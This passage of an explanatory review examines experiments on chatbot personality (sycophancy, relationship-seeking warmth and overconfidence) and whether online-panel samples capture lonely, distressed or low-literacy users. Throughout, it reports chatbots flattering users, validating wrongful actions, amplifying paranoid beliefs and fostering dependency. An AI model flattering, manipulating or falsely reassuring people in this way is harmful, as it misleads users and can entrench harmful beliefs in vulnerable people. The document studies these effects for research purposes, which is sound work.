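# Testing Chatbot Personalities with Vulnerable People: Limits of Sampling and Research Ethics

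## What is being tested, and who counts as a vulnerable user?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models. Developers first train these models to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, then adjust them, often with human ratings, towards answers that people like. This adjustment shapes manner as well as content, so two chatbots can present the same facts differently, one gushing and one dry. *Chatbot personality* means a chatbot's stable manner of treating the user (how warm, agreeable or confident it is), as distinct from the information it provides.

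Researchers run experiments to find out whether some chatbot personalities harm people. Many recruit from online research panels, whose members (also called crowdworkers) sign up to take part in paid studies through platforms such as Prolific, CloudResearch and Mechanical Turk. The worst fears are about other people, such as a widower who talks to nobody else or a student in the first weeks of a psychosis, a condition in which a person loses touch with reality. Whether findings carry over from panel members to people like these depends partly on what the experiments vary and partly on what makes someone vulnerable.

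### Flattery, friendship and false certainty

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating the user more than the facts or good judgment warrant. Suppose a user writes that she skipped her sister's wedding because the invitation came late, and asks whether that was fair. The chatbot answers, "Absolutely. You protected your boundaries, and that took courage." The reply contains no factual errors, which is why this kind of sycophancy is hard to measure. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call it social sycophancy: affirming the user's actions, perspective and self-image. A chatbot can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by telling a user who confesses to wrongdoing that they did the right thing. The researchers found that chatbots, across 11 leading models, affirmed users' actions 49% more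 often than people did.

Sycophancy covers several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, a chatbot might agree, compliment the user, or do both. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 Prolific members to read conversations between a chatbot and a user and rate the chatbot. The ratings sorted into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Raters tended to think well of excited chatbots and badly of obsequious ones, with uncritical agreement in between. Two experiments that increase a chatbot's sycophancy may therefore have tested different things.

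Relationship-seeking is behaving in ways that build a social bond with the user. For example, when a user thanks the chatbot for a soup recipe and says goodnight, it might reply, "I'll miss this. I was feeling a bit lonely before you came by." *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) lists the components of this trait as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure that deepens over time, and signs of personal investment in the user. The researchers also had a language model score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for the trait, and the scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale.

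Overconfidence is expressing more certainty than the chatbot's accuracy supports. An overconfident chatbot, asked whether a cold remedy is safe with blood-pressure tablets, answers "Yes, completely safe", even though that depends on the remedy and the tablets. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reviews earlier research, which found that English-language models are *less* accurate when they produce markers of certainty. The conversational format seems to increase overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models assign up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers that a user supplies.

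These traits probably occur together in real products. Rehani and colleagues found a consistent link between how sycophantic and how empathetic a chatbot seemed. But experimenters can vary the traits separately. Cheng and colleagues did this in one study with a reply's warmth and whether it took the reader's side, and warmth had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Those participants read a single reply about an imagined dilemma, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of warmth over weeks of use.

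### What a trial measures

The standard method is the randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign participants to different treatments, such as a warm chatbot or a neutral one, and compare the groups afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the chatbot. The average effect is the difference between the groups' mean outcomes.

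An average can hide a lot. Take an invented trial with 1,000 participants, of whom 950 have plenty of company and 50 are isolated. Half of each kind get the warm chatbot. A month later everyone fills in a loneliness scale from 0 to 100. Among people with company, the warm chatbot lowers loneliness by 1 point relative to the neutral one. Among isolated people it raises loneliness by 10 points. The average effect is

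0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 10 = −0.45

and the headline would be that warm chatbots slightly reduce loneliness. The result for isolated people is a subgroup effect, a treatment effect that differs between one kind of participant and the rest. Isolation, the trait that marks the difference, is the moderator.

If the trial recruited 200 isolated people instead of 50 and both effects stayed the same, the average would be 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, and the same chatbot would appear to do harm. The average becomes positive once isolated people make up more than one in eleven of the sample. With no isolated people, the trial would show a one-point benefit and contain no information about the people who fared worst.

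A moderator can be a belief about the chatbot as well as a diagnosis or demographic fact. Cheng and colleagues found larger effects of sycophancy among participants who saw the adviser as more objective. Researchers randomly assign the chatbot but not the moderator, so a trial like the invented one would establish that isolated people react differently, but not whether the cause is isolation itself or something that goes with it, such as depression.

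### Vulnerable by group, vulnerable by situation

A vulnerable user is someone more likely than others to be harmed by a given chatbot behaviour, because of either a lasting trait or a temporary situation. These two kinds of vulnerability call for different ways of finding such users.

One way to define vulnerability is by membership of a group, such as people with a psychiatric diagnosis, people with low literacy, or the young. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly this approach when it singles out people with psychosis, autistic traits, social anxiety or insecure attachment (a lasting unease about closeness to others). A panellist in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* said that adolescents are in a sensitive period of brain development that makes a chatbot's "pseudo-relationship" more gripping. Groups are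 convenient because a recruiter can include or exclude people based on their answer to one question. But they are an imprecise guide to vulnerability, since many people with a diagnosis are doing well at the time of a study and many others are struggling without one.

The other way to define vulnerability is by situation, such as bereavement, a crisis or a spell of isolation. These situations can affect anyone and are temporary, which makes them hard for researchers to screen for. A questionnaire on day one of a four-week trial will miss a participant whose father dies in week three. The product itself can also create the situation, even for users who belong to no recognised risk group. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 58 users of a companion chatbot called Soulmate after its operator shut it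 down. Users likened the loss to a death, and some tried to rebuild the companion on other chatbots.

Vulnerable groups and vulnerable situations overlap. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated and lonely, so belonging to the group makes the situation more likely but not certain. The ethics boards that must approve research on people, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States, use separate legal definitions. A US study faces stricter review once it exceeds minimal risk, meaning the risk of daily life or routine examinations.

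The definition refers to "a given chatbot behaviour" because a person can be vulnerable to one behaviour and not another. A pharmacist whose marriage has just ended would catch a wrong dose at once, however confidently the chatbot stated it, but she may have much less defence against a chatbot that tells her every evening that the break-up was entirely her husband's fault. A retired builder with a large family nearby may find praise from a machine silly, but if he reads slowly and has never looked up a medicine in a reference work, a confident error about his tablets could put him in hospital. A trial that enrolled only vulnerable people like the pharmacist could correctly find overconfidence harmless to them and miss the danger to people like the builder.

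### Why these users might react differently

The main concern is for people who are lonely, distressed or have low literacy, and the hypothesised route to harm differs for each group. Some evidence supports parts of these hypotheses, but in each case the full link between a chatbot's behaviour and harm to a person rests mostly on argument.

Lonely people may come to harm by growing attached to a chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues argue that isolation predisposes people both to longer and more frequent chats and to seeing human qualities in machines. A relationship-seeking chatbot then supplies the signals of a bond. Unlike a person, it carries no risk of rejection and has no needs to accommodate, which they expect to appeal especially to socially anxious people. If chatting displaces human company, the user has fewer chances to recover and fewer people who might question a strange idea. But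 a chatbot may also comfort lonely people and leave them better off, and Kirk and colleagues count reduced loneliness among the benefits that some earlier accounts report. Correlations don't settle whether chatbots help or harm lonely people. Diel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) of 21 papers in which loneliness and chatbot use were associated in both directions. They also cite a study that followed adolescents over time, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. That pattern is consistent with people using chatbots heavily to cope with problems they already had.

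Sycophancy is the main trait of concern for distressed people because the fear is that chatbots will validate their harmful beliefs. Dohnány and colleagues call this mechanism bidirectional belief amplification. For example, a user might say he suspects his colleagues are plotting against him, and the chatbot agrees that this sounds worrying. He then states the suspicion more firmly, which shapes the next answer because a chatbot conditions each reply on the conversation so far. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, so each round of agreement may influence them more than it would others. *ELEPHANT* (2025) makes a milder version of the argument for everyday personal advice, where validation may entrench a user's least constructive reading of a quarrel.

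Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop only on simulated users, which were language models instructed to play a person with given traits. In 300 conversations between two copies of the same model, each side's paranoia increased the other's. This is decent evidence that a chatbot will become more paranoid when talking to a paranoid user. It cannot show that a real person would become more paranoid in response, and real people may ignore a bad reply. Acknowledging someone's feelings is also an ordinary part of comforting them, so a chatbot that never validates feelings might serve distressed users badly too.

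The hypothesis about low literacy, meaning difficulty in reading and using written information, concerns overconfidence. UC Irvine (2025) reported research by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. Steyvers calls the difference between what models know and what people think they know the calibration gap. When a person sounds confident, that is some evidence that they are right, but Dohnány and colleagues point out that chatbots sound fluent and sure whether or not they are correct. A strong reader can check the answer against another source. Someone who struggles with a package leaflet has fewer ways to do that and may have to rely mostly on the answer's tone.

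That last step is an extrapolation from people in general, and it is the least supported of the three hypotheses. The closest support in Diel and colleagues' review is a cited work suggesting that false answers may do more damage to users who don't speak English, because models have less training text in other languages. People with low literacy may use or trust chatbots less than confident readers who overrate their ability to spot a mistake.

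### How often does harm occur?

Nobody knows how often chatbots harm users' mental health or how serious the effects are, and the fullest account of why is a scoping review by Diel and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, August 2026). It covers 119 articles and, as a scoping review, maps the field without grading the quality of each study. The reviewers judged it unclear how often the psychiatric, social and cognitive harms discussed in the conceptual articles occur, and how much they affect users. They concluded the same about sycophancy. Many articles describe how it could reinforce harmful thinking, but no research had measured its effect on users' symptoms.

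To estimate the rate of harm, one would want to know how many at-risk people use chatbots, how often the chatbots respond badly to them, and how often a bad response does damage. Surveys put the share of people who use chatbots for mental health between a quarter and a half. But estimates for clinical populations are largely absent, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital. OpenAI's internal classifiers flagged about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, over a million people, as showing signs of severe distress. No outsider has verified that figure, and it counts distress from any cause.

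Researchers have studied the second quantity most. Of the 29 articles on chatbots as mental health support, 18 sent scripted messages to a chatbot and judged the replies. These tests show that chatbots can give bad replies, but it is harder to tell how often real users get them, because scripted tests usually begin with an empty chat, while real users bring long histories that can change the answers. Diel and colleagues cite one survey that suggests harmful content is uncommon for regular users. There is almost no work on the third quantity. Of the 36 articles on emotional dependence, 19 report correlations from a single point in time. Of the seven on "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that chatbot use might trigger or feed, six are conceptual and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

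News reports and lawsuits describe terrible individual cases, but they cannot show how often such harm occurs. *Mass media narratives of psychiatric adverse events associated with generative AI chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) concludes that only systematic research and formal safety monitoring can determine whether the harms reported in the media match real clinical patterns. The National Academy of Medicine's panellists thought chatbots are probably harming people, but that nobody can yet measure how much.

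Diel and colleagues' review has its own weaknesses. They left out studies that focused on benefits, so the review cannot weigh benefits against harms. They also say they found no randomised trials, which they attribute to the ethical difficulty of running trials on harm, yet they describe one with 981 participants. In that trial, the experimental manipulation had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. The review's account of the experimental evidence was already out of date when it was published, because its searches ended in November 2025, before Kirk and colleagues' trials or Cheng and colleagues' article in *Science* appeared.

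## Who took part in the main experiments, and what did they find?

Cheng and colleagues tested flattery in single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues tested friendliness over four weeks. Two smaller trials also gave people a chatbot for weeks at a time. The four projects had about 7,100 participants in total, enough to provide a fair amount of evidence about the average person. They provide much less evidence about lonely or distressed people, and most of it comes from side analyses.

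### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves as one party to a quarrel, for instance over household chores. The researchers chose quarrels from a Reddit forum where strangers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's users. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or change something.

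In the third experiment, 800 people chatted for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their past. It is the most informative of the three because these participants had something of their own to defend. Cheng and colleagues report in the preprint of their *Science* article that they recruited 1,713 Prolific members and asked whether each had been through something "very similar" to any of four situations: a dispute about relationship boundaries, meddling in someone else's business, leaving someone out, or making someone uncomfortable. The researchers screened out the 881 people (just over half) who reported no close match, and paid them for their time. Another 32 failed an attention check.

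This filter was unrelated to mental health, but it limited what the experiment could find. The researchers chose fairly low-stakes conflicts, partly to spare participants distress. The four situations cover a falling-out over a party invitation but not a man's suspicion that his colleagues are plotting against him, which is the kind of conversation where people most fear a flattering chatbot. The filter may also have excluded some isolated people, because they have fewer friends to fall out with.

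Both chatbots in the live experiment ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o but had different hidden instructions. One was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. People who talked to the agreeing chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to make amends than people who talked to the disagreeing one. The effects were larger with imagined quarrels, at 2.04 and 1.53 points for feeling in the right and 1.45 and 1.03 points for willingness to make amends. Perhaps people are harder to sway about events they lived through, though the two kinds of experiment also differed in other ways.

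In the live experiment, participants rated the agreeing chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The researchers also looked at messages that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Among those who had received a disagreeing reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeing one. Writing such a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, but still far from a real apology. The researchers measured all the outcomes in the same sitting as the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether anyone's relationships suffered.

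The size of these effects is hard to interpret because there was no neutral chatbot. The 1.04-point gap between the two groups could mean that flattery made people surer of themselves, that condemnation made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval. When they compared both versions with commercial models, only the agreeing version endorsed users' actions about as often as real products do. So the live experiment compares something like an ordinary chatbot with an unusually harsh one, and the gap probably overstates the effect of flattery compared with a tactful, honest reply.

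If the experiment were repeated with vulnerable people, the harsh version could be the more dangerous of the two treatments for someone with severe depression, because it calls the user's conduct morally unacceptable.

### Can anyone be susceptible?

The effects barely changed when the researchers took participants' traits into account. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues concluded that "anyone" can be susceptible to sycophantic AI, not just vulnerable or technologically naive people. The *Science* article makes the weaker claim that "almost anyone" can be susceptible, and that the risk is "not exclusively" one for vulnerable groups.

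Simple arithmetic supports part of this. The average gap between the live-chat groups was 1.04 points on a scale from 1 to 7. One person can shift by at most 6 points, so at least 17% of participants must have reacted to which chatbot they got. If only 5% had reacted, each would have had to shift by more than 20 points. The real share was presumably much higher than 17%, since hardly anyone swings from one end of a scale to the other. Unless the sample included many vulnerable people, flattery (or condemnation) sways some people who aren't vulnerable.

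The experiments don't support the much stronger claim about "anyone." The average would be the same if half the participants moved by about two points and the chatbot had no effect on the other half. Controlling for traits can't rule this out, because the unaffected people may differ from the rest in some way that nobody measured.

Cheng and colleagues measured only participants' age, gender, race, attitudes to AI, how many AI models they had heard of, how much they used them, and personality. The personality questionnaire includes neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions, but it has only ten items for five traits, or about two per trait. The researchers did not measure loneliness, depression or delusional thinking. They therefore have good evidence that sycophancy affects people outside the vulnerable groups, but no evidence on whether it affects people in those groups more. The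 statement that "anyone can be susceptible" does not mean that everyone is about equally susceptible.

The *Science* article has some signs that people differed in how they responded. Effects were larger among participants who saw the adviser as objective, and flattery did more to convince people that they were right if they had a positive attitude to AI. Both results come from the imagined quarrels. According to the preprint, participants filled in the attitude questionnaire after reading the chatbot's reply, so the reply could have changed their attitude. This makes it hard to treat a positive attitude to AI as a pre-existing trait that shows who is at risk.

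### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 3,534 British adults through Prolific for two trials that ran between April and June 2025. They matched the sample to the census on age, gender and race. In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the shorter trial, 1,506 people had one session and a follow-up survey about a month later. Before assigning anyone to a treatment, the researchers excluded people who failed attention or engagement checks. In the longer trial, 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed until the end.

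The sample included people who use chatbots in the way that worries researchers. A third of participants in the longer trial had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. They had mostly used general products such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

The researchers changed the chatbot's internal workings rather than giving it written instructions to be friendly. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that makes the model's replies more relationship-seeking when added to those internal values and colder when subtracted. They could add or subtract the whole vector or half of it, or leave the model unchanged, which gave five doses. The method also kept the treatment stable. In simulated tests, the steered model's manner hardly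 changed when a user asked for a different one, while a chatbot that got its personality from written instructions changed easily.

Raising the dose made the steered model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest, though participants encountered a somewhat narrower range of settings. Some of the trial's results may therefore be effects of flattery.

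Participants grew more attached to the friendly versions than to the cold ones. On scales from 0 to 100, those with a friendly chatbot scored 10 points higher on feeling that it understood them and 6 points higher on sadness that the week's conversations were over. They also relied on the chatbot a little more and found it a little easier to confide in. Attachment was strongest at the moderate friendly dose. People found the warmest version somewhat off-putting, so a trial with only a very friendly and a very cold chatbot could miss the setting that produces the most attachment. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already between the unsteered model and this moderate dose in friendliness.

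In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at parting rose over the month in every group, and it rose faster with the friendly versions. Kirk and colleagues apply a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it, since people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

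To test attachment, the researchers also told participants at the end of the study that the servers would shut down. Participants could leave at once or spend extra time, unpaid, saying goodbye to the chatbot. In the longer trial, 44% said goodbye, about twice the rate among people who had only one session. The researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so this comparison is rough. Goodbye rates did not differ significantly overall between the friendly and cold versions, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

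This attachment came with no visible change in mental health. The researchers combined questions on depression, anxiety and wellbeing into an index of emotional health. After four weeks, the friendly and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from one another). The 95% confidence interval, the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −0.05 to 0.05. This is an unusually precise null result, and it means that a friendly chatbot did almost nothing to the *average* participant's emotional health compared with a cold one. The groups differed by 0.04 on an index of social health, built from questions about loneliness and contact with others, but this difference was not significant.

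The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal, emotional topics or British politics. Those who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the one-session trial suggests that discussing politics had improved people's emotional health somewhat, while discussing emotional topics had not changed it. The researchers lean towards interpreting the difference as a missed benefit rather than a harm.

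### The one-in-23 figure

The trial result that sounds most like a measure of harm is that for every 23 people who get a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, the researchers would expect one more to show what they call a dependency profile. They estimated whether each participant's liking for the chatbot and sadness at parting from it rose or fell over the month. They counted people whose liking fell while their sadness rose as showing signs of dependency, and 23% of participants fit this pattern. The friendly versions raised this share by a little over four percentage points, and one divided by that difference gives 23. The figure was one in 11 when comparing people who had a friendly chatbot and discussed emotional topics with those who had a cold one and discussed politics.

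The classification behind the one-in-23 figure depends on the direction of the two trends, so a small drop in liking and a small rise in sadness are enough. The figure is therefore not a rate of addiction or illness. The sadness measure is a single question, and scores rose mainly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. The statistical evidence is also modest (p = 0.025, in a test that looked only for an increase). It is still reasonable to conclude that friendliness pushes some people towards wanting without liking.

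Kirk and colleagues point out that they studied a general population. They write that recent reports of mental health crises indicate routes to outright harm for vulnerable users. The reports they cite are newspaper articles about deaths and lawsuits. The trial did not test this warning, so the warning should not count as one of its findings.

### Compared with no chatbot at all

Comparing friendly and cold chatbots would not reveal harm that both caused equally. To detect such harm, a trial also needs a group that uses no chatbot.

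In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) recruited 183 Prolific members and randomly assigned them either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle. Only members with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier Prolific studies could join. Both groups did their task for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The demands were heavy for paid online research. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots to prove they had done the task, filled in four surveys, and spoke to a researcher on Zoom on the first and last days. Base pay was $110, with weekly bonuses. In total, 155 people finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games. As planned in advance, the researchers analysed only those who finished.

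The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought their task had affected their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.5 for the word-game players. By day 21 the groups no longer differed. These null results are much weaker evidence than those of Kirk and colleagues, because a trial of this size would often miss a difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

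Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a pattern within the Replika group. People who wanted company most on day one tended to see more human qualities in the chatbot, and people who saw more human qualities reported that it had a larger effect on their social lives, usually for the better. The researchers suggest that wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as more human, which then leads to the larger reported effects. Part of the pattern may reflect how people fill in questionnaires, because word-game players who attributed a mind to their game also reported larger effects on their social lives. When the researchers measured social health directly, instead of asking people what the chatbot had done for them, seeing it as human made no significant difference.

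*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the joint trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, had many more participants but no chatbot-free group. Its 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Their average age was 40, nearly half had full-time jobs, and 72% had never used a companion chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and topic (personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked). The engaging voice comes closest to a test of personality, because the researchers instructed it to be more responsive and expressive. But they compared it mainly with plain text, so any difference could be due to the use of voice or the more expressive manner.

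Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. They also found that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy use, so people whose month was going badly may have talked to the chatbot more. That would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot had no effect.

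Published accounts disagree on whether the nine combinations made any difference. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Fang and colleagues report that users of either voice finished slightly less lonely and less dependent than users of text. Diel and colleagues, in their 2026 review, report that the experimental conditions had no significant effect. There is good reason to distrust the voice result, which comes from an analysis comparing people who used the chatbot for equally long. The voices themselves changed how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. Six minutes a day is therefore typical for a voice user but a sign of unusual keenness in a text user. Matching people on time compares different kinds of people and partly undoes the random assignment.

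### Did lonely or distressed participants react differently?

Kirk and colleagues had the best data for answering this. Before the first conversation, they measured depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact in all 2,028 people in the longer trial. Their main analyses used these scores to adjust the final results for where each person had started, which makes the estimate of the average effect more precise. Testing whether lonely people reacted differently would require an *interaction*, a term that lets the chatbot's effect vary with a person's starting loneliness. The main analyses of mental health have no such term.

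Fang and colleagues tested whether the effects depended on people's starting scores. They report that personal conversations led people who already socialised little to socialise even less (p = 0.02). That would be important if it held up, but the four outcomes, each with four comparisons between treatments, gave about 16 chances to find an interaction. At least one result this strong would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. None of the significant interactions they list involves starting loneliness.

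Two of their other results are statistically stronger. People who were already emotionally dependent on the chatbot ended up less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. People whose use was already problematic (compulsive or excessive) did worse if they had to discuss impersonal topics. However, the researchers took these "starting" scores after a week of chatting, so neither result is about people who arrived vulnerable. The scores were also very low on average, so the results may depend on a small number of people.

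Fang and colleagues also found that certain people finished the month lonelier, including those who tend to attach strongly to others and those who avoid their own emotions. This finding covers people in all nine conditions, and everyone had a chatbot. Without a chatbot-free group, the study can't show whether chatbots contributed to this loneliness or whether people like this would become lonelier over any four weeks.

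Guingrich and Graziano, whose study had the chatbot-free group, planned in advance to study vulnerability. They sorted the Replika users into "vulnerable" and "non-vulnerable" using five indicators from the first day's survey, including how many mental health conditions a person currently had. They predicted that vulnerable people would be more likely to report that the chatbot had affected their social lives. Only 78 Replika users finished the study. Even if they were split evenly, 39 and 39, the comparison would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is large for ten minutes of chat a day. Sorting people into two groups also discards information, because someone just over the threshold counts the same as someone in serious trouble. A null result from a test like this is weak evidence that vulnerable people are safe. The prediction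 also covered effects of any kind, so a person the chatbot had comforted would support it as much as a person it had harmed.

In the same trial, loneliness on day one had practically no relationship with how humanlike participants found the chatbot (a correlation of 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The wish for company had a stronger relationship, with a correlation of 0.40. Loneliness doesn't always come with a wish for company, since Guingrich and Graziano note that people who have been lonely for a long time may distrust others and stop seeking contact. A trial that screens for vulnerable users with a loneliness questionnaire might therefore miss some of the people most likely to bond with a chatbot. With so few participants this is only a hint, but larger trials could check it by adding a few questions.

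### The four projects side by side

| Project | Participants | Treatment and comparison | Average result | Analysis of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 people in the US, 800 of them in the live chat | Agreeing or disagreeing replies, in one sitting | People felt more in the right and less willing to make amends | Tested demographics, personality, and attitudes to and use of AI, but no measure of loneliness or mental illness |
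| Kirk and colleagues | 3,534 UK Prolific members | Five doses of relationship-seeking, for one session or four weeks | More attachment; no detectable change in emotional or social health | Measured loneliness and distress at the start, and adjusted for them in the main analyses |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 ChatGPT users for 28 days | Text or one of two voices, with three kinds of topic; no chatbot-free group | Heavier users fared worse; accounts of the treatment effects conflict | Tested starting scores and traits, with many comparisons |
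| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 Prolific members, of whom 155 finished | Replika or word games, for 21 days | No significant difference in loneliness or social health | Split 78 Replika users into two groups using five indicators |

Flattery changed people's judgements within minutes, but a month of friendly chat did not change their mental health. These results are compatible, because Cheng and colleagues asked people about a quarrel they had just discussed, and a fresh opinion about one event is easy to change. Loneliness and depression change slowly and have many causes, so ten minutes of chat a day may be too little to affect them in four weeks. The people in the most alarming news stories often talked to a chatbot for hours a day, while the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged 28 minutes a day.

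None of the four projects varied how confident the chatbot sounded or measured whether people acted on a wrong answer about, say, their medicines, so they didn't test the effects of false certainty. Their findings have some relevance to a pharmacist whose marriage has just ended, but almost none to a retired builder who reads slowly and trusts a confident tone.

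## Are lonely, distressed and low-literacy people missing from online panels?

Online panels include many people with symptoms of depression and anxiety, probably a larger share than the general population does, so the common objection that panel members are too healthy to stand in for at-risk users is mostly wrong. Whether they are too well connected to represent lonely users is unclear, because the evidence is indirect. The objection is largely right for people with low literacy, and the entry rules of many chatbot studies make the problem worse.

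### Distress is common on panels

*Are Mechanical Turk worker samples representative of health status and health behaviors* (Walters, Christakis and Wright, 2018) reports on 984 American Mechanical Turk workers who in 2016 answered questions from two national health surveys. Two of the questions form a short screen for depression. After adjustment for sex, race, education, income and employment, workers were 2.26 times as likely to screen positive as adults in the national survey. The ratio was above three among people in their thirties and forties, but only 0.61 among those aged 50 and over. Older workers therefore seemed less depressed than their peers, although the confidence interval (0.38 to 0.99) only just excludes 1, which would mean no difference.

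People may admit more on a web form than to an interviewer, which could explain part of the overall gap. The workers filled in a form alone, while participants in the national survey answer its depression questions in a face-to-face interview.

*Freely Generated Word Responses Analyzed With Artificial Intelligence Predict Self-Reported Symptoms* (Kjell, Johnsson and Sikström, 2021) also found high rates among 411 Mechanical Turk members. On standard questionnaires, 37% scored above the cut-off for major depression and 33% above the cut-off for an anxiety disorder. Such a score is a reason for a proper assessment, not a diagnosis. The researchers note that these rates are higher than in the general population, but that earlier studies disagree on whether Mechanical Turk members are more depressed and anxious than community samples, less so, or about the same.

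Some of the distress reported in online panels isn't real, because a person who clicks down the same column of a symptom questionnaire without reading it can look severely ill. To find such people, Hays, Qureshi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having “Syndomitis” or “Chekalism”*, asked 6,832 Mechanical Turk members surveyed through CloudResearch whether they had either of two diseases that don't exist. About 15% claimed at least one. These people reported an average of 15 health conditions, compared with four among everyone else, and scored much worse on depression. Their answers also contradicted each other on a sleep scale where half the questions run in the opposite direction. Everyone in the sample had completed at least 500 earlier tasks with a success rate of at least 95%, so a good record did not guarantee honest answers. Hays and colleagues also cite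 a study by Ophir and colleagues, in which including inattentive people raised the estimated rate of depression by about 50%.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole excess. Even if it inflated Walters and colleagues' result by the full 50%, the corrected ratio would be about 1.5, and they had already removed people who failed an attention check. In Hays and colleagues' data, people who did not claim to have a fake disease averaged 53 on a depression scale with a US average of about 50 and a standard deviation of 10. That difference is small, but if scores follow a bell curve, it raises the share of people above 65 from 6.7% to 11.5%.

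These results are fairly old and come from Mechanical Turk, whereas most of the trials described earlier recruited from Prolific. *Understanding the development of depression through emotion beliefs, emotion regulation* (Peter, Riddle and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent survey of 410 British Prolific members, matched to national statistics on age, sex and ethnicity. Of these, 39% had at least moderate symptoms of depression, including 9% in the scale's top band, "extremely severe". In a second sample, recruited from a research participation pool and social media, the figures were 29% and 4%. A Prolific sample like this clearly includes distressed people, but the paper can't establish that Prolific members are more depressed than other British people, because its two samples differed in age and ethnicity and it gives no national rate on the same scale.

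None of this shows how many panel members have psychosis or are in an acute crisis. The depression questionnaires cover symptoms of depression over the past week or two, not delusions or hospital stays. Even someone in the "extremely severe" band was well enough to log in, read a consent form and answer questions for about 20 minutes. Many people in crisis couldn't do that, and a patient on a psychiatric ward may not have a computer. Someone in the first weeks of psychosis may not know anything is wrong, so they might not report it even if asked directly.

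Attention checks that remove careless people may also remove some of the most seriously depressed ones, because trouble concentrating is a symptom of depression. Researchers will overestimate distress if they drop the checks, but may underestimate it if they make them very strict.

### Loneliness is harder to judge

Walters and colleagues did not ask about loneliness, and a surplus of depressed people on panels does not establish a surplus of lonely people. Depression and loneliness often go together, but many depressed people have families and friends.

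Kirk and colleagues' longer trial included roughly 80 people who turned to AI every day for company or support. Some of them were presumably lonely, but a sociable person might also talk to a chatbot every day.

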